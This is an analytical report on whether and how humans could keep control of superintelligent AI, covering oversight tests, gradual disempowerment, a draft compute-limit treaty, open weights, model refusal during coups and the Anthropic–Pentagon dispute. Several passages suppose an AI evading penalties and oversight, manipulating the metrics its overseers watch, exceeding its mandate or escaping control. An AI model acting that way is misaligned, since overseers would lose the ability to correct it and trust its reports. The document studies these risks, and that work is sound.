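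An adult patient may refuse an operation that would save her life, and doctors respect her refusal even when they are sure she is wrong. This suggests that running one's own life can matter more than making the best decision, or even than surviving. But the patient risks only her own life, whereas voters who reject a better road authority also risk the lives of children and of everyone who voted for it. The case for self-government is therefore strongest when the people who decide bear the consequences, as when a town chooses how to use its park, and weakest when a worse decision kills bystanders.

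Road deaths are a reason to adopt better road rules, whoever thought of them. They also support giving up the power to reject an AI system's rules, but only if people would use that power to reject enough good rules to matter. A legislature could leave individual decisions to the system, as many legislatures leave interest rates to a central bank, and keep the power to dismiss it. The legislature would then get nearly all the benefit of the system's judgement, with some protection in case the system was less benevolent than it seemed. This compromise answers most of the case for handing government over to AI, provided that the legislature really could dismiss the system.

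### Could people check a ruler far more capable than themselves?

Legislators who couldn't set interest rates themselves can still see whether prices are rising too fast, question the central bank's governor and appoint a new one. Rost asks whether similar arrangements would work for a superintelligence, and chooses a favourable case. The system has one limited job, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty, and tries to do it. Human governments keep all other powers, can suspend or dissolve the system, and must regularly renew its mandate. He then applies six tests from political theory, the study of institutions and AI safety research.

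| Test | What it requires | Why a superintelligence would struggle | What might fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for its decisions | No human may be able to follow its reasoning | New political theory |
| Accountability | Overseers can see what it does, question it and impose penalties | Overseers can't evaluate its answers, and it may evade penalties | Technical progress |
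| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | It would have to accept limits that it could overcome | Technical progress, though this is open to dispute |
| Non-domination | People can effectively contest what it does | The gap in ability gives it unchecked power | New political theory |
| Subsidiarity | It decides only what local and national bodies can't handle | It outperforms them at nearly everything, so its job keeps growing | Better design |
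| Resilience | Society copes if it fails | Too much depends on a single system | Better design |

Rost classes the failures of legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity and resilience as structural, meaning they would remain however engineers built the system. Designers might still fix the last two. Several systems with different aims could check one another, and independent courts could hold each system to its mandate. But these limits would be under constant pressure. A legislature that sees the system succeed may vote to give it more to do. In an emergency the system may exceed its mandate, and people grateful for the result may approve it afterwards. Few problems fall within a single department anyway, since a treaty on emissions also affects energy, trade and jobs. Even if voters approved every extension, their representatives could end up with little left to decide.

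History offers some hope that a powerful ruler will step down. The Romans gave a dictator full authority for at most six months, and in 458 BC Cincinnatus resigned after sixteen days, once he had dealt with a military crisis. But other Romans could have punished him if he had stayed. A superintelligence that valued human control might resign just as readily, but nobody could force it to.

Rost thinks political theory needs new ideas about legitimacy and non-domination. He distinguishes reasoning people can't see from reasoning they couldn't follow even if they saw all of it. Engineers might solve the first problem by learning to read a system's internal workings. Rost expects the second to remain, because the system would govern better than humans by thinking in ways they can't. This may be too pessimistic. Solving a hard sudoku takes much longer than checking a finished one, and a system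 could likewise find a policy by incomprehensible means and then defend it with reasons people can check. Such reasons would be harder to find for a policy whose main benefit was preventing a war twenty years later.

In human institutions, one weak check rarely ruins the others. A central bank can be secretive and still have to answer a committee's questions, and politicians can replace its governor if the answers are poor. Rost argues that with a superintelligence, the checks would weaken together. Citizens who assess its reasons, committees that question it and courts that overrule it would all need to be able to judge independently what it is doing. If none of them can, they will miss the same bad decisions, and adding another committee would not help.

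The same problem weakens the case for handover. Raz's hiker can count the clients who come back. People under a superintelligence could count some things, such as road deaths, but the system would know which figures they were watching and could influence those figures. It might also be the only one able to tell whether the figures still measured anything important. So even if the ruler were benevolent, as in the thought experiment, people might be unable to establish that it was.

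A critic may object that Rost guarantees the failure by defining the ruler as far beyond human ability and then testing it against theories that require roughly equal ability. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same tests, so the tests don't reject everything. This only partly answers the objection, because his conclusion still depends heavily on his definition. His analysis shows what would follow if the gap in ability were so wide that overseers could no longer judge the system for themselves, but not whether or when such a gap would open.

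### Losing influence without handing it over

People could also lose control without choosing a new ruler. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humans may lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture. This could happen even if no AI system seized power and each one did what its owner asked.

The argument starts with why institutions serve people. People steer them deliberately by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. But institutions also depend on people, and Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen it stop. Consumers can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and consumers have money because somebody wants their work. American workers receive about 60% of national output as pay, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of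 that output. A government needs taxpayers, so even a selfish one has some reason to keep its people healthy and fairly content.

AI could remove that dependence. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into more complex work. AI may compete in nearly every kind of mental work, including the jobs they would move into next. A company that insists on human supervision of every decision would lose business to one that doesn't. Training a human expert takes years, while a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computers. Employers must also pay a minimum wage and social contributions for humans but not for machines. Once people expect machines to take over a profession, fewer of them train for it, which makes the machines more necessary.

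The loss then spreads from work to politics. If a government gets 80% of its revenue from workers and 20% from AI companies, a general strike would ruin it. If workers provide only 5%, the government can ignore the strikers but not the companies. Kulveit and colleagues expect such a state to have little incentive to keep its citizens represented. Citizens could still try to vote for protection, but the companies could use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, and the resulting laws would make the companies even richer.

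In the milder version, people live well on shares or state benefits while the economy increasingly serves the purposes of AI systems. In the harsher version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities, even though the economy looks rich. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in extinction and that nobody has a plausible plan to prevent it. They also say that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough. This is a difficulty for both the outcome view and the process view. Every step could be legitimate, with each company obeying the law and each voter choosing freely, and people could still end up with no control.

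The last steps of the argument are the least convincing. Somebody would still own the AI companies and receive their profits, and owners who disliked what their AI systems were doing could order them to stop. The more natural result would be rule by a few very rich owners, or by politicians who had gained control of the systems. The owners would lose out as well only if their AI systems deceived or disobeyed them, which is ordinary misalignment. An opposition party could also campaign against a government that let people go hungry while data centres had all the electricity they needed.

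The owners might control less than this suggests. Most shareholders know little about what their companies do from day to day, and an owner who stops a harmful but profitable practice may lose customers to a rival that continues it. AI systems could also manipulate the public without telling outright lies, as advertisers already do. These replies make it plausible that nobody would be fully in charge, but they don't show how every owner would lose the power to spend the profits. So Kulveit and colleagues make a better case that most people would lose their influence than that everyone would. The difference may be small for a person without shares, but it matters to a government choosing a remedy, because spreading ownership would help against rule by a few but not against machines that ignore their owners.

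Evidence so far suggests that any such change is slow. Kulveit and colleagues themselves note that labour's share of American output has stayed near 60% for over a century. In a lecture covered by The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said that if people who expect machines to take over had heard five or ten years ago what today's AI can do, they would probably have predicted much higher unemployment than there is. This is evidence against confident forecasts of rapid displacement, but weaker evidence against a process that is gradual by definition. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they also assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while employers still needed people for much of their work, people would keep much of their influence.

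Oil-rich countries are a partial precedent for governments with a large income that doesn't depend on their citizens' work. Several governments that live on oil money instead of taxes give their citizens generous benefits but little say. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and is still one. It still taxes its workers, so it isn't a full test, but it suggests that established institutions can survive this kind of income.

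### Can democracy survive an aligned superintelligence?

A superintelligence that simply works as intended could cause the same loss faster. Liberal democracy depends on no person or office being able to defeat all the others. Suppose a defence ministry builds the first superintelligence, it obeys the head of the project, and he refuses to give it up. If the president sends the army, it will lose, and nobody can enforce a law that parliament passes against him. If he is a convinced democrat, elections will continue, but only because he allows them.

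One argument is that superintelligence would end liberal democracy by default, even if it were perfectly aligned and a democracy built it. This is a political counterpart to the claim that superintelligence would kill everyone whoever builds it, because neither depends on the builder's nationality or motives.

Democracy might survive in two ways. Progress could be slow, and control of AI widely shared, so that no new system could overpower all the older ones together. This would preserve the balance of power, but it would also give many more people dangerous abilities. Alternatively, a dominant system could refuse any order to cancel elections or take away people's rights. It would have to refuse such orders even from its makers, who then could not correct a mistake in how they had defined democracy. Later generations might be unable to adopt a better kind of constitution or vote to remove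 the system.

The argument depends heavily on one system being able to defeat everyone else. A builder with a lead of a few weeks might not have that power, and early on the army could cut the electricity. A government could also require several separate bodies to approve important instructions before the system became that strong. These are good reasons to doubt that democracy would end automatically. But a parliament has to put the precautions in place beforehand, because it will be too late once someone has refused to obey it.

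### What the companies say

Ball adapted OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus* from his Harvard lecture of 22 October 2026, with a note that the views were his own. He describes a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts, allocate capital and manufacture goods better than any human competitor. Its managers would only slow it down, so they would have a strong incentive to stop interfering. If this happened throughout the world economy, humans would lose what he calls their primacy. He leaves open whether they would live comfortably on the machines' wealth, lose influence collectively, or be ruled by a few powerful people.

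Ball thinks most of the industry quietly expects this. He says insiders accept it, without necessarily liking it, "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable". He told the audience that he despised this consensus. But according to The Harvard Crimson, he conceded that many basic principles of liberalism might have to be abandoned if autonomous companies began to outcompete human-run ones.

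His remedies have problems of their own. According to The Harvard Salient, he suggested restricting knowledge of AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry, with incentives for companies to cooperate. The magazine objects that this would give a monopoly to a few firms, presumably including OpenAI. The article is hostile, and part of this conclusion is its own inference, but the difficulty is real, because a small group with exclusive access to the best AI is what a human takeover would need.

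A month later, the dispute reached Anthropic. According to Yeni Şafak's summary, Axios reported on 25 November that some employees associated with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believed that humans will and should safely hand over authority. CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* gives a milder version, in which employees think humanity may eventually need to hand over certain decisions. The difference matters because people already let software make certain decisions, and hardly anyone objects. Axios relied on unnamed sources, and Anthropic's rivals benefit when it looks sinister. In an old internal slide quoted by Lovely, co-founder Jared Kaplan asked about the company's vision of a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The slide shows that the idea circulated at Anthropic, but not that the company adopted it.

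Amodei rejected the claim the same day, in a post that NDTV Profit reproduces. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have always said it makes better or faster decisions than democracy, and that even if they were right, nobody should give up legitimacy or self-determination in exchange. He added that this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI". The parallel is not exact, because much of the case against autocrats concerns their cruelty and mistakes, which a benevolent superintelligence would not share. But the part about self-determination does apply, and by relying on it Amodei applies the process view even to a ruler that governs well.

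He also distinguishes governing from doing tasks. An AI system that drives a car, designs a cancer drug or writes a program is not running the world, and he expects this kind of automation to save many lives. He would still limit it in some areas, such as where AI systems build their own successors or where workers need time to adapt. He thinks society, governments, companies and individuals should each make some of these decisions.

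The distinction between performing a task and governing is useful for a single task, since an AI that drives a city's taxis does not govern the city. It is less useful for many tasks together. Drafting a budget, assessing tax returns and choosing which hospital to expand are all tasks, and a government that automated each of them separately might end up handing over the work of governing. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on safety at OpenAI, discusses a harder case in Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026). In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei suggested, with a good deal of uncertainty, that AI systems might one day distribute resources according to what they thought worth rewarding in humans. A system that decided everyone's income would certainly be doing more than a task. Barak compares such systems to parents and considers the arrangement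 close to a benevolent dictatorship.

If the change comes gradually, people need some way to notice it. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, wants companies to report to the government how much of their work they have automated, according to Mowshowitz. Without such reports, nobody outside the companies could tell how far automation had gone, though people would still have to decide how much is too much.

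Other leaders have supported human control without saying much about how to keep it. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that nobody should accept a handover of society to AI, and that avoiding one would probably require the whole industry to change course. The statistician Will Fithian, quoted in Common Dreams, replied that Wang had said neither what he would do instead nor that Meta would slow down. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, has also rejected the silent consensus. Amodei accuses some of his rivals of repeating slogans about human agency while selling much the same products as Anthropic. He competes with them, but anyone can check his charge by comparing the products.

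Barak wants nobody, including the AI itself, to have a monopoly on intelligence. He credits the survival of the United States to its checks and balances, since not all its presidents have been saints or geniuses. He rejects the argument that safety requires putting a careful laboratory, a government or an aligned AI in charge. He points out that Soviet spies and terrorists were also real dangers, but people later regretted giving up some freedoms for protection. He admits that the trend is against him, because the strongest systems need ever more money and computing power, which few organisations can afford.

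In a later post that Mowshowitz describes, Barak proposes that humans use AI to monitor AI, and that aligned systems stay far enough ahead of misaligned ones to stop those from endangering the world. He expects the current path to fail. His proposal would require a cap on the speed of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

Mowshowitz concludes that the industry has no plan for keeping humans in charge. Every alternative he has seen to handing control to AI seems to him worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligence. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon gives a reason to take this seriously. Roon writes that it is easy to oppose handover in principle, but organisations that embrace AI tend to succeed and, whatever their original goal, end up giving more of themselves to it. This is one insider's impression, though it fits the competitive pressure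 that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Mowshowitz is right that none of the companies has explained how humans would stay in charge of much more capable machines while competing to build them. But not building superintelligence also needs a plan, because it is stable only if every country capable of building it refrains.

Lovely still maintains that the public should have decided whether to build AI at all, and says that Amodei's calls for democratic control don't answer this objection. He asks whether any public would vote for a technology designed to replace its labour. He also notes that Amodei thinks AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2027, but expects joint oversight by democratic governments to take years. Amodei has also said that he wouldn't yet give legislatures a role in writing Claude's principles, because they are too slow. If both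 estimates are right, the decisions that were supposed to be made democratically will be made before democratic oversight is in place.

That is a strong objection to how the companies have acted, but it doesn't settle whether people may ever hand over power. Lovely sees a great difference between individuals choosing to give particular decisions to machines and a few technologists making that choice for everyone, permanently. A handover approved by a large majority in a fair vote would fall somewhere between the two. Voters could legitimately authorise a trial, as long as the next vote could end it. It is much harder to see how they could authorise a permanent handover, since most of the people living under it would have been born too late to vote.

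## What does each view put first, and where do they conflict?

Governments can't do everything at once, so the difference between the outcome view and the process view matters most when they decide what to do first.

The outcome view supports a halt if developers are unlikely to learn to align a superintelligence in time and a single developer anywhere could kill everyone. Anyone who accepts both claims should want every country to stop or at least slow work on superintelligence, with enough inspection for rivals to trust one another, while researchers work on alignment. People who think careful developers would usually succeed have much less reason to want a halt, and would put safety rules and alignment research first.

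The process view puts first people's right to authorise and challenge the power others hold over them. A few companies already have such power without a mandate, and it may be harder to take back later. The view's proposals are mostly legal. They include a public decision on whether anyone may build superintelligence, limits on what companies may do in the meantime, and enforceable accountability through reporting duties, penalties and a regulator able to stop a project. People who doubt the extinction argument would add competition and labour law, and might leave out the public decision on superintelligence.

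The two programmes can help each other. A halt would give legislatures time to write laws, and a regulator able to stop a project could enforce a halt. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) connect the two through international law. They argue that the right to life and the *precautionary principle* already oblige states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. Under this principle, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing measures to prevent harm that may be irreversible. If they are right, a legitimate government owes its people protection from extinction. But lawyers dispute what exactly the principle requires, and it doesn't settle whether a state should choose a treaty, a licence or a ban. The principle could also count against a surveillance system that people might never manage to dismantle.

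The table gives the likely effects of six measures on two dangers.

| Measure | Misaligned AI takes over or kills everyone | A few people use AI to rule without authority | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty to halt superintelligence | Much less likely, if it covers every capable country | Less likely for companies, more likely for the enforcers | Nobody gets a system that could overpower everyone else, but governments gain powers to watch and punish |
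| Independent audits | Somewhat less likely | Less likely | The same tests can reveal unintended goals and hidden loyalties, if auditors have full access |
| Whistleblower protection | Somewhat less likely | Less likely | Employees often know first, though this helps less as AI replaces them |
| Licensing | Less likely, if the regulator can judge safety | Could go either way | Companies need public permission, but officials gain a hold over them and small rivals may give up |
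| Open model weights | More likely for very capable models | Less likely, within limits | Nobody can monopolise the model, and nobody can recall it |
| Single national project | Less likely if it ends a race, but foreign rivals may speed up | More likely | Fewer teams cut corners, but whoever controls the project has no domestic rival |

Audits and whistleblower protection reduce both dangers, so they are a sensible place to start. They would not satisfy someone who thinks alignment is hopeless, because a developer could pass every available audit, protect its whistleblowers and still build the system that person fears. That person would want a halt, even if enforcing it required some undesirable powers.

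### Who would enforce a halt?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) shows what those powers might be. The draft treaty, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November, is one way to carry out the ban that the Statement on Superintelligence called for a month earlier.

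The United States and China would lead the coalition, since most of the strongest developers are there. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but let others continue, the next developer would catch up within a couple of years. An executive council would run the agreement, starting with only these two members because a small council can change the rules quickly.

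The main limit is on the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. The draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs are unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the treaty would forbid anyone to train another model on that scale. People could keep using existing models.

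Inspectors can't watch every computer, but training on this scale takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Police and intelligence agencies would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity use, informants and surprise inspections, and the coalition would track new ones from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (a leading AI chip) outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, running at half their rated speed, would need two to four years to reach the upper threshold but only a week or two to reach the lower one.

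A limit on computing power would soon stop working if researchers kept finding more efficient methods. The number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer would no longer need approval. The treaty therefore also forbids research that would make general AI systems more capable or make violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, few enough for inspectors to interview them. Work on narrower systems, such as self-driving cars, could continue. A country that built superintelligence anyway would face sanctions first, and then whatever other means the members chose to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project, wording that would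 allow sabotage or force.

Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", since governments could abuse their control of computing facilities, monitoring of training runs and lists of researchers. But Scher and colleagues argue that the present course is much worse, because a private company will probably build superintelligence, and if it is aligned, perhaps one to ten people will control the most powerful technology in the world. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict publication of nuclear research. The safeguards they suggest are narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries.

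Their comparison favours the treaty less than it seems to, because those ten people would have this control only if alignment worked, which Scher and colleagues don't expect. Suppose alignment has a 10% chance of working. The present course then has at most a 10% chance of leading to permanent rule by a system's owners. If the treaty had a 15% chance of turning into a lasting tyranny, it would carry the greater risk of tyranny, and its supporters would have to justify it by the 90% chance that the system escapes human control on the present course. That is reason enough for people convinced that alignment will fail, but they would then be supporting the treaty as a way to avoid extinction by giving up some freedom. Only people who think alignment may well succeed can also recommend it as the freer option.

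The council also poses a difficulty for the process view. Its two founding members govern just over a fifth of humanity, and only one of them holds competitive national elections. The halt might last for decades. The draft suggests conditions for ending it, such as a years-long record of solving alignment problems, but somebody would have to decide when researchers had met them. Other countries could demand a vote on that decision, and researchers could demand a court to hear their complaints. These rights would make abuse harder, but they would also slow the response to a secret project. A court that protects a wrongly accused researcher for six months might also protect a guilty one.

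Scher and colleagues recognise that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and they propose to introduce it in stages, beginning with transparency between states. This would also make the treaty more legitimate if governments set up the courts and published the inspection reports before they took on stronger powers. But waiting makes the halt harder to enforce, because chips spread and AI methods improve.

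### One project or many?

A government that doesn't want to halt AI development might instead merge its developers into a single project. In the racing model, teams take fewer risks when there are fewer of them, and a single project would have no domestic competitor to race against. But the merger would also remove any domestic competitor that could stop the project's head. Even a treaty halting development might lead to a single project, since Scher and colleagues suggest a globally monitored development project as one condition for lifting the halt.

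Whether merging AI companies into a single project is worthwhile depends on how much it raises the chance of a human takeover. Suppose five racing companies carry a 20% chance of AI takeover and a 2% chance of human takeover, and that merging them would cut the chance of AI takeover to 10%. If human takeover is half as bad as AI takeover, merging reduces the expected harm as long as the chance of human takeover stays below 22%. If the two are equally bad, it has to stay below 12%. Nobody can measure these chances well, but supporters of a single project ought to say roughly how large an increase they would accept.

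American atomic weapons are the usual precedent. The Manhattan Project gave the United States a monopoly on the bomb, but it lasted only four years, and spies inside the project helped the Soviet Union end it. A national project removes rivals at home but not abroad, and foreign governments may speed up their own work when they see one start. In 1946 Congress tried to keep the monopoly out of military hands by putting the work under a civilian commission, which at first also had custody of the bombs. That division of control was easier to maintain than it would be for superintelligence, because a president who wanted to misuse a bomb still needed a crew to drop it, and a bomb could not run a government department or design its own successor.

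A project could copy the principle by having one body train the model, another guard its weights and a third approve important instructions. It could also give courts, the legislature and opposition parties access to models as strong as the government's. Both arrangements make a coup harder, but they also give more people a chance to steal the model. Several governments could run the project together, which would stop a single president from taking it over. But they would probably move more slowly, and a member that left could take its knowledge home and restart the race.

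People who care most about extinction will be attracted to merging AI developers into a single project if racing is the main reason developers skimp on safety. If nobody knows how to align the system, however slowly they work, merging removes much less of the danger, and these people would be accepting a higher risk of a coup for little added safety.

### Can open weights protect freedom?

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download, run and alter them. This is the clearest way to stop a company or a president from keeping a model to themselves. Nobody can cut off a newspaper or an opposition party that has its own copy, and outside researchers can look for hidden loyalties without asking permission.

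But once a model's weights are public, nobody can recall the copies. If researchers discover a year later that the model can help someone design a virus, the developer can't correct the versions on other people's computers. Users can also retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Someone who fears a home-made pandemic, or a misaligned system running where nobody can switch it off, will therefore want developers to keep the weights of very capable models secret.

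Open weights also spread power less evenly than people might expect, because whoever owns the most chips can run the most copies of the same model. A student with a good laptop and a company with a data centre could have identical weights, but the company would be able to run a hundred thousand copies while the student ran one slowly. Publishing weights protects people against being cut off from a model, or deceived about it, much better than it protects them against the owner of the largest data centre.

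Publishing model weights could even lead to more surveillance later. The draft treaty concentrates on training because no existing model is dangerous enough to require control over everyday use. Scher and colleagues warn that once developers have trained a model that can cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments will have to monitor use as well, which is more invasive. If that model's weights were public, monitoring could mean inspecting computers in offices and homes. Someone who values freedom from the state therefore has a reason to oppose publishing the most dangerous models.

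Delay would be a reasonable compromise. A company could publish a model's weights a year or two after first using it, once outsiders had tested it and people had prepared for its worst uses. Waiting keeps both choices open, but the public would always be a year or two behind, and if progress were fast enough, a year's lead might let a company seize power. The compromise also assumes that testers can recognise a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues point out that there is no reliable way to predict when dangerous abilities will appear.

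### Obedience or refusal?

AI developers also have to decide whom a model should obey. Suppose a defeated president says that fraud cost him the election and orders an army of AI systems to guard his palace, while the certified winner orders the same systems to remove him. If the systems obey whoever has the access codes, the defeated president stays in the palace because he still has them. To obey the rightful president instead, the systems would have to judge which of the two that is.

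Human officers sometimes have to decide whether to obey leaders they consider illegitimate, but there are thousands of officers and they disagree. Ten thousand copies of one model would probably all decide the same way, so a small error in how the model judges legitimacy could determine what happens to a whole country. The outcome view also gives good reason to want obedience, because people can correct or switch off an obedient system. A system that overrules its makers whenever it judges them illegitimate closely resembles the one in the extinction argument.

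One answer is to let an AI system refuse but not resist. It could openly decline to fire on a crowd, but it would not lie, sabotage equipment or prevent anyone from switching it off. The usurper would have to find human soldiers or another model. This seems much better than either extreme, but a system that accepts retraining also accepts it from the usurper, who can remove its objections. If the system rejected all retraining, he couldn't do this, but nobody could correct its mistakes either. So a model's refusal can delay a coup and make it visible, but lasting protection requires somebody else to control who may retrain the model.

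Two leading developers have published rules on this. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, as a soldier or an official might refuse, even if Anthropic gives the order. Claude should judge legitimacy by whether someone gains power through a fair process, answers to courts and voters, and acts openly. Anthropic also tells Claude not to resist shutdown or retraining, so the constitution addresses both dangers. It covers Anthropic's models for the general public, and the company says that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it.

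OpenAI's Model Spec, in its late 2025 versions, relies more than Anthropic's rules do on a chain of command, in which the company's rules come first, then the instructions of businesses that build on its models, then those of users. It rules out mass surveillance and the erosion of civic participation, but largely as uses that OpenAI will not allow. It also bars models from taking it upon themselves to enforce law or morality. These rules leave less room for a model's own political judgement and depend more on OpenAI staying trustworthy. Anthropic's rules offer more protection against Anthropic itself, but they depend on the model to judge whether a government is legitimate.

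Either company can change its rules at any time, and training may not make a model follow a published rule. Someone with the process view would also ask why a private company should write a definition of legitimacy that an army might one day have to follow.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic fought over a version of that question. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used Claude since March 2025. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises a legal petition in which Anthropic says the department demanded in September 2025 that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it gave up all its restrictions except its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal weapons that choose their targets without a human.

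After talks failed, President Trump told every federal agency on 27 February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. In March, Hegseth's department formally named Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws. The formal letter was narrower than Hegseth's order. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, read it as requiring contractors only to keep Claude out of their work for the department.

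Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports that the department argued that once it acquires a technology, it must be free to use it for any lawful purpose, and that it would not let private vendors dictate military operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends this position for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but he thinks the armed forces can't plan around an essential supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of its product. The democratic case for this position is that voters elected the president, Congress can legislate on weapons and surveillance, and nobody elected Amodei, as he has said himself.

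Anthropic answered that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance violates fundamental rights, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The company does not object to military work as such. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) emphasised that Anthropic was the first leading developer to put its models on the government's classified networks.

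The courts have so far split. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) opens by describing the government's evidence as "slim". MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports one of the contradictions she found, that Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers to compel Anthropic to supply its technology days before calling it a threat to national security. She also found that Anthropic had no secret access to models running in national security systems. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning contractors from all business with Anthropic. But the ruling does not oblige anyone to use Claude,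 as National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW* explains, and the government may still choose another supplier.

A federal appeals court in Washington, which considered the designation under the other law, showed more deference to the department. In April it declined to intervene early, weighing what it called a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judges managing military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it ruled for the department, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from doing things the department considered necessary and authorised, according to Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The dissenting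 judge saw no legitimate security concern.

The department can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and contracts, while the California ruling lets civilian agencies and contractors use it for other work, according to Business Today's *DC appeals court Pentagon blacklist against AI startup Anthropic. What it means?*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company says the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad importance, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed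 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to do so, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Lin and Thayer both accept that Anthropic may criticise the government and that the department may buy from someone else. They disagree about what the government may do to a supplier that says no.

On the process view, each side is partly right. By Lazar's standard of who should hold power, an elected government has a far better claim than a company to decide how a country defends itself. But Lazar also asks how power is used, and if Lin's findings are right, the government does badly on that test because it labeled a critic a security risk without notice. The two disputed uses, mass surveillance and weapons that need no human to fire them, would also both help in a coup, so a supplier that withholds them acts somewhat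 like an officer reluctant to take part in one.

Still, it would be unwise to rely on a company for that protection, since Anthropic's policy or ownership could change. If Congress wrote both restrictions into law, "all lawful uses" would exclude the restricted uses no matter what any supplier wanted. Without such a law, the phrase protects citizens only as far as existing statutes do, and the government that wants to use the technology is also the first to interpret those statutes.

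According to Anthropic's petition, the appeals court majority held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". If so, a developer that trained a model to refuse orders for a coup might also count as a supply chain risk, at least when the people giving the orders insisted they were lawful. Katsas's concern is real, because a model that stops working during a battle could get soldiers killed. But if a government can remove a safeguard against usurpers by blacklisting the supplier, the safeguard won't protect anyone from that government.

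### What have the companies promised?

In September 2026, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments then cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators whatever its rivals did, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

The essay mainly addresses the danger that competition pushes developers to build systems they can't control. Evaluators could also help against secret loyalties if they are allowed to look for them and publish what they find. Coordination between companies is harder to judge because it would reduce racing, but a few chief executives who agree among themselves how fast the world gets a new technology would have even more unauthorised power than they have now. A government could solve part of that problem by setting the pace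 itself or supervising the executives' agreement.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a *White House Accord on Super Intelligence*. The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company is to monitor its models' abilities and alignment and make sure they don't hack other systems, a clear response to the summer's incidents. An internal team and an outside auditor both check these controls, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports.

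The accord names no common auditor or standard test, though the companies will meet to develop standards, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. An executive order issued the same day told officials to propose a federal definition of "Super Intelligence" within 60 days, and to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows. Using the term so broadly would make a ban on superintelligence harder to write, because the same word would cover both spam filters and systems that could overpower every army.

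| | Danger it mainly addresses | Who could stop a project | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, November 2025 | Misaligned superintelligence | The member governments | Only if states sign it |
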